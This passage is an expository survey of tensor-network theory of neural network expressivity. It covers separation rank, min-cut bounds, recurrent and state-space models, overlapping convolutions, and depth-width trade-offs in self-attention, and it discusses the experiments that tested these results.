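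Other pooling windows give the network other preferences. Cohen and Shashua consider *mirror* pooling, in which each window joins a position with its left-right reflection, its top-bottom reflection, and its reflection in both directions. On an 8-by-8 grid with 10 channels in every layer, the theorem gives the following ranks.

| Partition of the grid | Square 2-by-2 windows | Mirror windows |
|---|---|---|
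| Top half against bottom half | at most 10 | at least 10^16 |
| Checkerboard | at least 10^16 | at least 10^16 |
| Checkerboard in one quadrant, reflected into the others | at least 10^16 | at most 10^5 |

The plain checkerboard doesn't distinguish the two geometries. On a grid with an even number of columns, a pixel and its left-right reflection fall on squares of opposite colour, so the checkerboard splits every mirror window too. Mirror pooling does badly on fine symmetric patterns, because all four positions in a window fall on the same side of the partition.

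Cohen and Shashua argue that square windows suit photographs because nearby pixels are more strongly correlated than distant ones. The argument works well for a network that models the probability of an image. It is weaker for a classifier, which has to model only what determines the label. If two neighbouring pixels were always equal, a classifier could use just one of them, so a separation rank of 1 across the split between them would be enough. High separation rank is necessary when the label depends on the two groups of pixels in combination.

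Their experiments use labels of that kind. Each input is a 32-by-32 black-and-white image of a distorted oval blob with holes in it. In one task the network classifies images by *closedness*, the number of pixels in the blob divided by the number after a standard procedure has filled its small gaps. This depends on neighbouring pixels. In the other task it classifies them by *symmetry*, the share of the blob's pixels that remain covered when the blob is flipped left to right, which depends on pixels that may be far apart. For each property, Cohen and Shashua labelled the 40 percent of images with the highest scores "high" and the 40 percent with the lowest "low", and left out the rest. Each task had 20,000 training images and 4,000 test images.

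The networks treated every pixel as a patch, giving 1,024 patches and five hidden layers. They used two representation functions, the pixel value and its negation, and had between 8 and 128 channels in each hidden layer. Square windows gave clearly higher accuracy on closedness and mirror windows on symmetry. Cohen and Shashua then added a ReLU after every convolution and replaced product pooling with average pooling in one run and max pooling in another. The same pattern appeared in both runs, although their theorem does not cover such networks.

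The networks' main problem was fitting the training images, not overfitting them. This is expected if the wrong geometry leaves a network unable to represent the task, but it is not conclusive, because gradient descent can also fail to find a function that the network can represent.

The shallow networks in the same experiments, with up to 4,096 channels, did much worse:

| Shallow network | Closedness | Symmetry |
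|---|---|---|
| Product pooling | about 62% | about 77% |
| ReLU, average pooling | about 58% | about 55% |
| ReLU, max pooling | chance (50%) | chance (50%) |

Weight sharing explains these results more simply than the low separation rank of shallow networks, which is Cohen and Shashua's explanation. A shallow network with shared weights ignores the order of its patches, which here are single black or white pixels. With product or average pooling, its output depends only on how many pixels are white, so these accuracies measure how well a blob's size predicts its label. With max pooling, the output is the same for every image that contains both black and white pixels, so the network can do no better than chance. The comparison between the two deep geometries is much better evidence for the theory.

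### The cheapest cut

With windows of four, 10 channels everywhere and 64 patches, the odd-even partition has a lower bound of 10^16 and an upper bound of 10^21. Levine and colleagues close this gap by treating the circuit as a graph.

Many different cuts can separate the same two groups of patches. Each one limits the rank to the product of the widths of the edges it cuts, so the cheapest cut gives the best limit. Levine and colleagues call the product of the widths the weight of the cut, and their rule is

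$$\operatorname{rank}\;\le\;\min_{\text{cuts}}\;\prod_{\text{edges cut}}(\text{width of the edge}).$$

A cut may pass through the outer edges, which have dimension M, as well as the inner edges, whose dimensions are channel counts. As before, cut edges of the same delta tensor count only once. For the odd-even partition of 64 patches, the minimum cut passes through one delta tensor in each of the 16 windows, so the upper bound is 10^16, which matches the lower bound.

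A binary tree over eight patches shows how the cost depends on the partition. Let all axes have length 10.

| Partition | Cheapest cut | Limit on the rank |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} against {5,6,7,8} | one edge near the top | 10 |
| {1,2,5,6} against {3,4,7,8} | two edges, one in each half | 100 |
| {1,3,5,7} against {2,4,6,8} | four edges, one in each pair | 10,000 |

A single edge carries all the information between the two halves. In the odd-even partition, each of the four bottom windows contains one patch from each group. Cutting higher in the tree would leave those two patches connected, so each window needs its own cut.

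Cui, Freedman and colleagues (2015), in *Quantum Max-flow/Min-cut*, studied the same rule for general tensor networks and compared it with the classical theorem about flows. In a network of pipes, the greatest flow from sources to sinks always equals the capacity of the smallest cut. In a tensor network, the widths along a cut are multiplied rather than added like pipe capacities. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a standard flow algorithm can find the smallest cut quickly. Cui and colleagues do not know whether the highest attainable rank is as easy to compute.

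### When a network reaches the limit

If every width is a power of the same whole number d, the highest rank equals the weight of the minimum cut. To prove this, Cui and colleagues first replace each edge of width d^m with m parallel edges of width d. By Menger's theorem, if the minimum cut contains k of these edges, k paths connect the two groups without sharing an edge. The proof then uses tensors that copy an index along each path. Each path carries d values independently of the others, so the whole matrix contains an identity block of size d^k, which is the weight of the minimum cut. By the determinant argument, almost all choices of tensors reach the same rank.

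A circuit has less freedom than a general tensor network because its delta tensors are fixed. Levine and colleagues prove that its rank still reaches the limit when all its channel counts are powers of one whole number. All the ranks in the eight-patch table are therefore attainable, and so are the limits for a network with 64, 128 and 256 channels, since these are powers of 2. For other channel counts they prove a weaker guarantee. The rank is at least the minimum cut recomputed with every width rounded down to a power of a whole number p, using whichever p gives the largest value. Rounding can put this bound well below the limit. For example, widths of 100 and 64 become 64 and 64 for p = 2, or 100 and 10 for p = 10. In simulations, Levine and colleagues report that ranks rarely fell below the limit, and then only slightly.

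The rank can fall short of the minimum-cut limit even in a very small tree. One example from Cui and colleagues amounts to a chain of three nodes joined by edges of width 2. The middle node has one outer axis, of length 2, and each end node has two, of lengths 2 and 3. Separating the three axes of length 2 from the two of length 3 gives a matrix with 8 rows and 9 columns. The minimum cut has weight 8, but no choice of tensors gives a rank above 7.

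The loss of rank comes from the end nodes. For each index value on the edge between the left and middle nodes, the left node maps its two-valued axis onto a plane in a three-dimensional space. The edge has two index values, which give two planes through the origin, and these always share a line. The same happens at the right node. In general the middle node acts like a copying tensor, which passes the same index value to both ends, so the two overlaps occur together. Two different inputs then give the same output, so their difference gives zero, which lowers the rank by one. Widening either inner edge from 2 to 3 restores a rank of 8, although the minimum cut has weight 8 both before and after.

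Larger examples of this type reach only about 83 percent of the limit. Putting p copies side by side multiplies their ratios of rank to limit, so the rank can fall to an arbitrarily small fraction of the limit as p grows. But the logarithm of the rank, which determines how much entanglement the network can support, falls by only a few percent for large widths.

Forcing several nodes to hold the same tensor can lower the rank further. Cui and colleagues give a network in which every edge has width 2 and the minimum cut has weight 4, but the rank is at most 3 when all nodes share one tensor. In another network, the minimum cut has weight 8 and sharing lowers the rank to 6. *Matrix product states and the quantum max-flow/min-cut conjectures* (2018) gives an infinite sequence of graphs with constant width whose highest rank stays below the minimum cut. A convolution also repeats its weights across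 positions, so the minimum cut of an ordinary convolutional circuit is still an upper bound on its rank but may overstate the rank it can reach. The lower bound for windows of four still holds, because the weights used to prove it are the same at every position.

### Where to put the channels

The rule also suggests how to distribute channels between layers. Consider a circuit with windows of two patches and L = log₂ N hidden layers, whose channel counts are r₀ to r_{L−1}. For the partition into left and right halves, Levine and colleagues find that the cheapest cut has weight

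$$\min\big(r_{L-1},\;r_{L-2},\;r_{L-3}^{2},\;r_{L-4}^{4},\;\dots,\;r_0^{N/4},\;M^{N/2}\big).$$

The last two hidden layers enter without an exponent, so if either is narrow, it limits the rank by itself. Earlier layers have many positions in each half, and their widths multiply. With 64 patches, a rank of 1,000 across the halves requires at least these widths:

| Hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
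|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels needed | 2 | 3 | 6 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the cost is at the top, where the weight matrix between the last two hidden layers alone has a million entries.

For the odd-even partition, the weight is the smaller of r₀^{N/2} and M^{N/2}, and it doesn't depend on the later layers. Levine and colleagues give the exponent of r₀ as N/4, but it should be N/2, because a tree with windows of two patches has N/2 bottom windows and each needs a cut. The depth theorem also guarantees a rank of r^{N/2}.

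Most partitions lie between these extremes. If both groups consist of runs of ξ neighbouring patches, only the layers up to about log₂ ξ affect the minimal cut. An edge higher up the tree sits above whole runs from both groups, so cutting it does not separate them. Levine and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving the most channels to the layers up to about log₂ D when the objects to recognise are D patches across. Tasks that depend on matching opposite sides of an image need wide layers near the top, and they give faces as an example.

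They tested the rule with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, placed at random positions on a black 64-by-64 image. The digits were 8 pixels across in the local task and 32 pixels across in the global task. The networks had a 3-by-3 convolution followed by six hidden layers, each with a 1-by-1 convolution, ReLU and 2-by-2 max pooling. The wide-base design had 4r, 4r, 2r, 2r, r and r channels in the hidden layers, where r sets the overall size. The wide-tip design had the same numbers in reverse order. Both had 31r² + 50r weights, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the channels are distributed across the layers.

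Wide-base networks were significantly more accurate on the small digits, and wide-tip networks were clearly more accurate on the large ones. As r increased, both designs improved and the differences between them shrank. This fits the view that rank limits matter most when a network is short of capacity.

The experiment's results match the direction the rule predicts, but they do not test its numerical predictions. The networks used ReLU and max pooling, so the cut formula does not strictly apply to them, and nobody measured the rank that either task requires. The digits also had a single known size, whereas Levine and colleagues concede that natural images may not have a single most important length scale. To apply the rule to photographs, a designer therefore first has to find out which partitions the task depends on.

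## Recurrent networks as chains of tensors

A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a recording. It keeps a list of R numbers, the *hidden state*, and updates it at every step. The usual update adds a linear map of the old state to a linear map of the new input and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh:

$$h^t=\tanh\big(W^H h^{t-1}+W^I f(x_t)\big).$$

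As before, f(x) stands for the M numbers that the representation functions compute from one input element. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, replace the sum and the tanh with an entry-by-entry product, written ⊙:

$$h^t=\big(W^H h^{t-1}\big)\odot\big(W^I f(x_t)\big),\qquad y=\sum_\gamma c_\gamma h^T_\gamma .$$

Levine and colleagues call this network a recurrent arithmetic circuit. It computes exactly a matrix product state, the chain-shaped tensor network. They note that practical recurrent networks combining the same product with other nonlinear functions have outperformed many standard designs.

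### Three time steps

If the initial state makes W^H h⁰ a vector of ones, three steps of the circuit are

$$\begin{aligned}
h^1_\alpha&=\sum_{d}W^I_{\alpha d}f_d(x_1)\\
h^2_\beta&=\Big(\sum_\alpha W^H_{\beta\alpha}h^1_\alpha\Big)\Big(\sum_d W^I_{\beta d}f_d(x_2)\Big)\\
h^3_\gamma&=\Big(\sum_\beta W^H_{\gamma\beta}h^2_\beta\Big)\Big(\sum_d W^I_{\gamma d}f_d(x_3)\Big).
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting each line into the next gives an output of the same form as the convolutional circuit's, with the coefficient tensor

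$$A_{d_1d_2d_3}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta=1}^{R}P_{d_1\alpha}\,Q_{\alpha d_2\beta}\,Z_{\beta d_3},$$

$$P_{d\alpha}=W^I_{\alpha d},\qquad Q_{\alpha d\beta}=W^H_{\beta\alpha}W^I_{\beta d},\qquad Z_{\beta d}=\sum_\gamma c_\gamma W^H_{\gamma\beta}W^I_{\gamma d}.$$

This is a chain of three nodes, and each additional time step adds another copy of Q. The inner indices α and β run over the entries of the hidden state, so the width of the chain equals the hidden size.

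Khrulkov, Novikov and Oseledets (2017), in *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks*, start from an arbitrary chain and read it as a network. Its update is

$$h^t_k=\sum_{i,j}G_{ijk}\,f_i(x_t)\,h^{t-1}_j ,$$

where G can be any array. With 50 representation functions and a hidden size of 100, G has 500,000 free numbers, while the circuit builds the corresponding node Q from only 15,000.

### What the hidden state can carry

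The update is linear in the old state, so the final output is linear in the state at any earlier time t:

$$y=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{R}h^t_\alpha(x_1,\dots,x_t)\;g_\alpha(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T).$$

The network's function is a sum of R products, each with one factor for the inputs up to time t and one for the later inputs. Across any cut in time, the separation rank is therefore at most R and the entanglement at most ln R. Whether a dependence fits within this limit depends on how many different cases the network has to distinguish when it processes the later inputs, not on how far apart the related inputs are.

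A function of 20 binary inputs that equals 1 when the last ten repeat the first ten, and 0 otherwise, requires the network to have a hidden size of at least 1,024. If the first ten inputs index the rows of a matrix and the last ten index the columns, the function's values form the identity matrix of size 2^10. The first half contains only ten bits, but a state that enters the output linearly needs a separate direction for every combination of those bits.

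This limit does not apply to ordinary recurrent networks, because their output is not linear in the state. One hidden unit with a tanh can compute tanh(x₁ + x₂), which cannot be written as a finite sum of products f(x₁)g(x₂). The rank limit is therefore a theorem about multiplicative networks and at most an analogy for ordinary ones.

### Chains compared with trees

A chain gives its lowest ranks to partitions that separate an initial stretch of the sequence from the rest, wherever the cut falls. A tree gives them to the blocks of features below its nodes. The cheapest-cut rule gives these limits for eight features when every axis has length 10:

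| Partition | Chain | Binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} against {5,6,7,8} | 10 | 10 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} against {6,7,8} | 10 | 100 |
| {3,4} against the rest | 100 | 10 |
| {1,2,5,6} against {3,4,7,8} | 1,000 | 100 |
| Odd against even | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A chain connects every pair of neighbouring features in the same way, whereas a tree connects features 4 and 5 very differently from features 3 and 4, because 4 and 5 meet only at its top node.

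Converting between a chain and a tree requires less extra width than converting either into a network with one hidden layer, whose coefficient tensor is a CP decomposition. Khrulkov and colleagues collect the worst-case bounds. A tree needs a width of at most r² to reproduce a chain of width r, because separating a block in the middle of a chain from its two neighbours cuts two edges. A chain may need a width of r^{(log₂N)/2} to reproduce a tree of width r over N features. With 64 features, for example, the first 21 consist of tree blocks of 16, 4 and 1, so separating them from the rest cuts three edges. A tree of width 10 can therefore require a chain of width 1,000.

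### Chains compared with one hidden layer

A chain never needs a larger width than the CP decomposition of the same tensor, but the reverse conversion is usually very expensive. Khrulkov and colleagues prove that almost every chain of width r over N features has a CP rank of at least

$$\min(M,r)^{N/2}.$$

With M = r = 10 and 20 time steps, the network with one hidden layer needs at least 10^10 channels. The bound and its proof follow the depth theorem for convolutional circuits. The example that reaches this rank is the test of whether neighbouring features agree.

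The required width also depends on the order of the inputs. One of their example functions multiplies together the inner products of x₁ with x_{N/2+1}, x₂ with x_{N/2+2}, and so on. A chain of width M can compute it if the network reads the two inputs of each pair one after the other. If the network reads the first half of the inputs and then the second, the required width is M^{N/2}.

The advantage measured on photographs was much smaller than the theorem might suggest. Khrulkov and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with four representation functions per image patch. Without regularization, the best test accuracy was 45 percent for the chain and 20 percent for the network with one hidden layer. The gap in training accuracy grew only polynomially with width. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that functions suited to natural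 images may belong to the negligible set that the theorem excludes, or that gradient descent may fail to find good weights. Widening the shallow network sometimes made it worse, which supports the second explanation.

Khrulkov, Hrinchuk and Oseledets (2019), in *Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace each product of an input number and a state number with another operation. Their theorems cover max(x, y, 0), a relative of ReLU. The coefficient tensor then no longer exists, so they study the table of outputs for all sequences built from M fixed templates. Some recurrent networks of this kind still need a shallow counterpart with at least

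$$\frac{2}{MT}\min(M,R)^{T/2}$$

channels, which is 10^8 for M = R = 10 and T = 20. But this no longer holds for almost all weights. A whole region of weight space contains networks that a shallow network with *one* channel can match. In their example every number in the state exceeds every number in the next input, so the maximum always discards the input, and small changes to the weights don't alter this. In random networks with six time steps, such cases became rarer as the hidden size grew.

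They also compared operations by test accuracy:

| Operation | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| x·y | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| max(x, y, 0) | 48.1% | 84.4% |
| x + y | 57.2% | 81.3% |

Rank does not easily explain the CIFAR-10 results. With addition, the update is linear in the state and the input together, so the output is a sum of separate functions of the patches, and its separation rank is at most 2 for every partition. Yet the additive network beat the multiplicative chain by 14 points, so the chain's lower score on these images was not due to a lack of capacity to relate patches. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the chain was two points better than the additive network.

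### A second recurrent layer

Recurrent networks can also have several layers, each reading the hidden state of the layer below at every time step. Levine and colleagues measure the benefit with the *start-end separation rank*, which is the separation rank between the first T/2 inputs and the last T/2. For almost all weights, they prove that it is

$$\min(R,\,M^{T/2})\ \text{for one layer, and at least}\ \binom{\min(M,R)+T/2-1}{T/2}\ \text{for two.}$$

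With a hidden size of 10, at least 10 representation functions and 20 time steps, the rank is exactly 10 for a one-layer network and at least 92,378 for a typical two-layer network. A single layer would therefore need at least 92,378 hidden units to match the two-layer network. Its state-to-state matrix alone would have more than 8.5 billion entries, compared with about 400 weights in the whole two-layer network. At 100 time steps, the two-layer bound rises to about 1.3 × 10^10, while the one-layer rank is still 10.

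The binomial coefficient counts the terms of a polynomial. Let a₁, …, a_R be the first layer's state at the midpoint. With the weights that Levine and colleagues choose for the proof, the second layer reads the first layer's state at every later step and multiplies the results. Each of the T/2 later steps contributes a factor that is linear in the a's, with coefficients that depend on the later inputs. For R = 2 and T = 4, the two factors give

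$$(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)(a_1c_1+a_2c_2)=a_1^2\,b_1c_1+a_1a_2\,(b_1c_2+b_2c_1)+a_2^2\,b_2c_2 .$$

One layer gives two terms, and two layers give three. In general, the output is a polynomial of degree T/2 in R variables, and the bound is the number of its possible terms. A determinant argument again extends the result to almost all weights.

The two-layer network is not a chain, because it uses the same state twice. No tensor network can copy a vector, since contraction is linear and copying is not. For example, doubling a vector v quadruples v ⊗ v. Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding copies of the inputs into the diagram, which then grows exponentially with depth. They conjecture a higher bound for deeper networks. For three layers and the same numbers as above, this bound would equal 10^10, the largest rank possible with 10 representation functions.

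The two-layer bound depends strongly on M. With only two representation functions, it falls from 92,378 to 11, barely above the rank of a single layer with 10 hidden units. Like the depth theorem, the bound does not measure how badly the smaller network would approximate the larger one's function.

Levine and colleagues tested depth on ordinary additive networks, keeping the state-to-state matrices orthogonal to stabilize training. In one task the network had to reproduce 30 characters from a 32-letter alphabet after a delay. In the other it had to decide whether the two halves of a sequence matched at all positions, half of them or none. For the same number of arithmetic operations, deeper networks handled longer delays and longer sequences. In one comparison on the matching task, a three-layer network succeeded with 120 characters and a one-layer network with only 40.

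This is good evidence that depth helps additive networks on memory tasks, but it does not test the combinatorial gap. A score that depends linearly on the number of matching positions can distinguish the three classes. For an alphabet of n letters, that number is a sum of at most n·T/2 products, one for each letter and position, so the task does not require a separation rank that grows faster than the sequence length.

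Ziv (2020), in *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a version of the matching task in which the strings to compare always had 30 characters and blanks filled the rest of the sequence. A three-layer network succeeded with sequences of 1,350 characters, and a one-layer network with sequences of 270. The difference nearly disappeared on real data. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time in a scrambled order, a three-layer network with 167,000 weights reached 97.2 percent accuracy, and a one-layer network with 187,000 weights reached 96.8 percent.

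### The same weights at every step

A recurrent network normally applies the same weights at every time step, which lets it process sequences of any length. Levine and colleagues assume this in their results, but the 2017 theorem of Khrulkov and colleagues allows a different array G at each step. Khrulkov and colleagues conjecture that the same bound holds with shared weights. For each combination of sizes they tried, they generated 1,000 random six-step chains, and all of them satisfied the bound.

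The function that tests whether the features in each neighbouring pair agree also proves most of the conjecture. With shared weights, the hidden state has to record whether the next feature opens a pair or completes one, and three numbers suffice for binary features. The first is 1 after an even number of steps if all pairs so far agree, and 0 otherwise. The other two are non-zero only after an odd number of steps, and they record the value of the unpaired feature. Features with M values need only M + 1 numbers. By the determinant argument, almost every shared-weight chain of hidden size r then has a CP rank of at least min(M, r − 1)^{T/2}. This is the conjectured bound when r exceeds M. Otherwise, its base is r − 1 instead of the conjectured r.

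Khrulkov and colleagues (2019) write that a network loses universality when it shares weights over time. A multiplicative chain can avoid this loss if its hidden state may grow, because it can then give each time step its own section of the state, so that the state also records the position in the sequence. With a hidden size of 190, a shared-weight chain can reproduce any chain of width 10 over 20 steps. A shallow convolutional circuit with shared weights cannot regain universality by growing.

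### State-space models

S4, which Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré introduced in 2021, is a *state-space model*, a recurrent design for very long sequences. Each layer updates its state by h^t = A h^{t−1} + B x_t, with fixed matrices A and B, and its output is linear in the state. One layer therefore computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as in the additive network above, with a separation rank of at most 2 across any cut in time. S4 relates inputs to each other through the nonlinear functions between its layers, which the chain theorems do not cover.

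The memory argument extends to state-space models with the update h^t = A(x_t) h^{t−1} + b(x_t), where A and b may depend on the current input in any way. The later output is linear in the state apart from an added term, so the separation rank across a cut is at most R + 1. The recurrence inside Mamba, a 2023 successor to S4, has this form. Neither this limit nor the two-layer bound of Levine and colleagues applies directly to a whole stack of such layers, so the experiments of Alexander and colleagues with S4 on shuffled audio test the theory on networks for which it is not exact.

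## Overlapping filters, attention and graph networks

The two-layer recurrent network exceeds the chain's rank limit because it uses each hidden state twice, once for the next time step and once for the layer above. Most modern networks also reuse values. Neighbouring filters in an ordinary convolutional network overlap, so they read some of the same positions. Each attention layer of a Transformer uses every vector in three roles, as query, key and value. A graph network sends each vertex's vector to all of its neighbours. None of these networks corresponds to a tree or chain with one leaf per input, and their rank limits are much higher.

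### Copies in the diagram

No tensor network can copy an arbitrary vector, so the diagram of any network that reuses values has to repeat its inputs, as the diagram of the two-layer recurrent network does. A delta tensor can copy the inputs themselves if they are one-hot vectors. For example, it turns e_0 into e_0 ⊗ e_0.

Suppose each filter covers two positions and moves one position at a time. After ten layers, a unit depends on 11 inputs, but its tensor-network diagram has 1,024 leaves. Running the neural network still takes little computation, because a computer stores each value once and reuses it.

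The minimum-cut rule still holds for the larger diagram, but a cut must now separate every copy of one group's inputs from every copy of the other's. The swapped agreement function, which equals 1 when feature 1 equals feature 3 and feature 2 equals feature 4, illustrates the effect. A tree-shaped circuit needs four channels to compute it without shared weights, and cannot compute it at all with them.

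An overlapping circuit needs only two channels, even with shared weights, to check that feature 1 equals feature 3 and feature 2 equals feature 4. Its filter covers three positions and moves one at a time, so it reads features 1–3 and then 2–4. Channel a outputs 1 if the first and last features in the window both have the value a, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the middle feature by multiplying by f₁ + f₂, which is always 1. The two channels of the first window add up to 1 exactly when features 1 and 3 agree, and those of the second window when features 2 and 4 agree. The next layer computes the two sums and multiplies them. Separating {1,2} from {3,4} now requires a cut through both windows, each with two channels, so the function's rank across this split can be at most 2 × 2 = 4, and it reaches that limit.

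### Overlapping filters

A filter's *stride* is the number of positions it moves between applications, and filters overlap when the stride is smaller than the filter. *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning* (Sharir and Shashua, 2017) extended the convolutional arithmetic circuit to overlapping filters. Each layer applies a different linear map to each position in the window and multiplies the results entry by entry. An overlapping circuit can compute everything its non-overlapping counterpart can, because it can multiply by a constant 1 at the positions it does not need.

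A circuit with overlapping filters can also compute functions that no coefficient tensor describes, because a patch that enters the circuit twice contributes products such as f₁(x)f₂(x), which the earlier formula does not contain. Sharir and Shashua therefore compare circuits by their outputs on every arrangement of M fixed template patches. They put these outputs in a matrix, with a row for each arrangement of the left half of the image and a column for each arrangement of the right half.

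Without overlap, the rank of this matrix is at most the number of channels in the last hidden layer. With overlap, it is exponentially larger for almost all weights. If the first layer has stride 1, filters more than half as wide as the image, and enough channels, the rank for an image of H by H patches is M^{H²/2}, the highest possible for such a matrix.

Practical networks use small filters and pool between them. For blocks that each contain a B-by-B convolution with stride 1 followed by 2-by-2 pooling, Sharir and Shashua prove a rank of at least

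$$M^{(2B-1)^2/4},$$

provided that B is at most H/5 + 1 and every layer has at least 2M channels. With M = 64, filters of size 3 give about 2 × 10^11 and filters of size 5 more than 10^36. A circuit without overlap would need that many channels in its last hidden layer. Two 3-by-3 convolutions in a row count as one 5-by-5 convolution, so this covers a common design.

They also trained ordinary ReLU networks with max pooling on CIFAR-10, after shifting and flipping the images or altering their colours to make them harder to fit. On the shifted and flipped images, networks without overlap needed more than 2,048 channels to match the training accuracy of 64-channel networks with filters of size 3 or more. On the recoloured images, no network without overlap matched even the smallest overlapping one, which had 2-by-2 filters and 16 channels.

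This gap has another possible cause. A network with 1-by-1 filters, shared weights and max pooling gives the same output when two pixels in the same pooling window trade places, however many channels it has. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this symmetry from that of the rank limit. Sharir and Shashua note that overlap may also make training easier. Among overlapping networks with the same number of weights, filter size made almost no difference, although the lower bound rises steeply with it. Sharir and Shashua suggest that a little overlap already gives a network all the capacity the task needs.

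### Area laws and volume laws

Physicists describe the capacity of a tensor network by how the entanglement between a region and its surroundings can grow as the region gets larger. Under a *volume law*, it grows in proportion to the number of sites in the region, where a site is one particle or one input. Under an *area law*, it grows in proportion to the size of the region's border. For a square of side α on a two-dimensional grid, entanglement grows as α² under a volume law and as α under an area law. In one dimension, the border of a run of sites is its two ends, so entanglement under an area law stays constant as the run gets longer.

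The chain follows an area law, because separating a run of sites from the rest cuts two edges, which limits the entanglement to 2 ln R. In a binary tree, a run of α sites consists of at most about 2 log₂ α blocks, so the entanglement can grow with the logarithm of α. A tree over a grid covers a square of side α with large blocks in the middle and small ones near the border. The number of blocks is proportional to α, which again gives an area law.

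Overlap changes this. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* proves that a circuit with L layers of K-by-K filters, stride 1 and no pooling between them can reach an entanglement of at least the order of

$$\min(\alpha^2,\;LK\alpha),$$

which is a volume law for regions with α below LK. The proof treats the stacked filters as one large filter, which can pair sites inside the region with sites outside it. Each pair multiplies the rank, and the number of pairs depends on how many sites lie within the filter's reach of the border. With 20 layers of 5-by-5 filters, LK is 100, though the combined filter is 81 sites wide, so the formula is accurate only up to a constant factor.

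The number of weights in such a network is proportional to LK². With a fixed filter size, a depth proportional to √N is enough to give a volume law over a grid of N sites. The table compares this with other networks that physicists use to represent quantum states. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, a single layer of hidden units connects to all the sites.

| Network on a grid of N sites | Entanglement of an α-by-α region | Weights needed for a volume law |
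|---|---|---|
| Tree of fixed width | at most proportional to α | exponential in N, by widening |
| Fully connected network | can reach α² | about N² |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | can reach α² | about N |
| Overlapping convolutions, no pooling | at least of order min(α², LKα) | about √N |
| Overlapping convolutions with 2-by-2 pooling | at least of order min(α², Kα) | about N, with filters as wide as the grid |

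For 10,000 sites, the three counts are 10^8, 10^4 and 100, before constant factors such as the number of channels. A network can thus reach high entanglement with few parameters, but it may not be able to represent a given highly entangled function, because a hundred parameters can describe only a tiny share of those functions.

The last row matters for image classifiers because most of them use pooling, and with pooling the guarantee no longer improves with depth. Sharir and Shashua's bound for pooled networks has a similar weakness, because for a fixed filter size it stops growing as the image gets larger.

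Physicists addressed the tree's limits with a network called MERA, which adds tensors that link neighbouring branches. Levine and colleagues point out that physicists had known for nearly a decade that MERA outperforms the tree. But the added tensors create loops in the diagram, which make it hard to compute a single entry of the large tensor, whereas an overlapping convolutional network computes an entry in one forward pass.

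Two-layer recurrent circuits fall between an area law and a volume law. The entanglement they can support grows at least with the logarithm of the sequence length. For a hidden size of 10, the natural logarithm of the lower bound on their rank is 11.4 for 20 time steps and 23.3 for 100. A single layer of that size can support an entanglement of only ln 10, or 2.3, however long the sequence.

### Self-attention

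A Transformer represents each position in its input, such as a word of a text, by a vector of d numbers, where d is its width. For position i, an attention layer computes a *query* from the vector x_i, and a *key* and a *value* from every vector x_j. It scores each position by the inner product of the query with that position's key, then adds up the values, weighted by these scores. Several *heads* do this in parallel with separate weights.

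Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, analyse a simplified layer with H heads:

$$y_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\langle Q_h x_i,\;K_h x_j\big\rangle\,O_hV_h\,x_j .$$

This leaves out the normalization, the ReLU layers and the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is a polynomial, as in the arithmetic circuits. Levine and colleagues justify the omissions with other groups' experiments. A language model that ran all its attention layers before all its ReLU layers had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 18.82, compared with 18.63 for the usual order and 29.2 for the best earlier recurrent network. Another group removed the softmax and found little drop in performance on nearly all of a set of synthetic tasks. But the reordered model still contained every ReLU layer, and neither experiment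 removed all of these parts at once.

In the simplified network, the separation rank is the same for every split of the positions into two equal groups. The layer treats all positions alike, so swapping the inputs at any two positions other than i leaves the output at i unchanged, and such swaps can turn any equal split into any other. Adding a position marker to each vector only shifts the variables, which leaves the rank unchanged. Attention therefore has no counterpart to pooling geometry. Its rank limits depend on depth and width and give no reason to prefer one arrangement of the input over another.

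### The depth threshold

Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so after L layers the output is a polynomial of degree 3^L. The number of different terms of degree n = 3^L in d variables, where d is the width, is the same binomial coefficient that gave the rank of the two-layer recurrent network. While n is much smaller than d, the logarithm of this number grows roughly like n, so each extra layer nearly triples the logarithm. Once n is much larger than d, the logarithm grows like d·L, so each extra layer adds only an amount roughly proportional to the width.

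Levine and colleagues prove that the separation rank follows this pattern for almost all weights. When L is below log₃ d, its logarithm to base 3 lies between

$$3^{L-2}\big(\log_3(d-H)+2-\log_3 2-L\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(3^L-1)\log_3(d+H).$$

A shallower network then needs a width doubly exponential in the ratio of the two depths to compute the same function. When L is well above log₃ d, the logarithm lies between about ½dL and 2dL.

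The threshold is about 6 layers at a width of 768 and 8.6 layers at 12,288, so most large language models are far deeper than it. At those depths, the theorem does not determine the best combination of depth and width for a network of a given size. A Transformer has about 12Ld² weights, so doubling the depth at a fixed size multiplies dL by only 1.41, well within the fourfold gap between the bounds.

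Levine and colleagues then trained ordinary language models, with all the omitted parts restored. These had 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million weights. For each pair of depths, the deeper network did no better at small sizes and clearly better once both networks were wide enough. At the smallest sizes it did worse, which the theory does not predict. The width d at which a network of depth L starts to lose to a deeper one closely follows

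$$\ln d = 5.04 + 0.0555\,L .$$

The fitted width grows exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, but much more slowly. If the threshold were at L = log₃ d, width would triple with each added layer, whereas the fitted width grows by less than 6 percent per layer. At 12 layers, the fitted formula gives a width of about 300, while the theory gives 3^12, or 531,441. The experiments therefore support the claim that width limits the use of depth, but they do not confirm the proposed mechanism.

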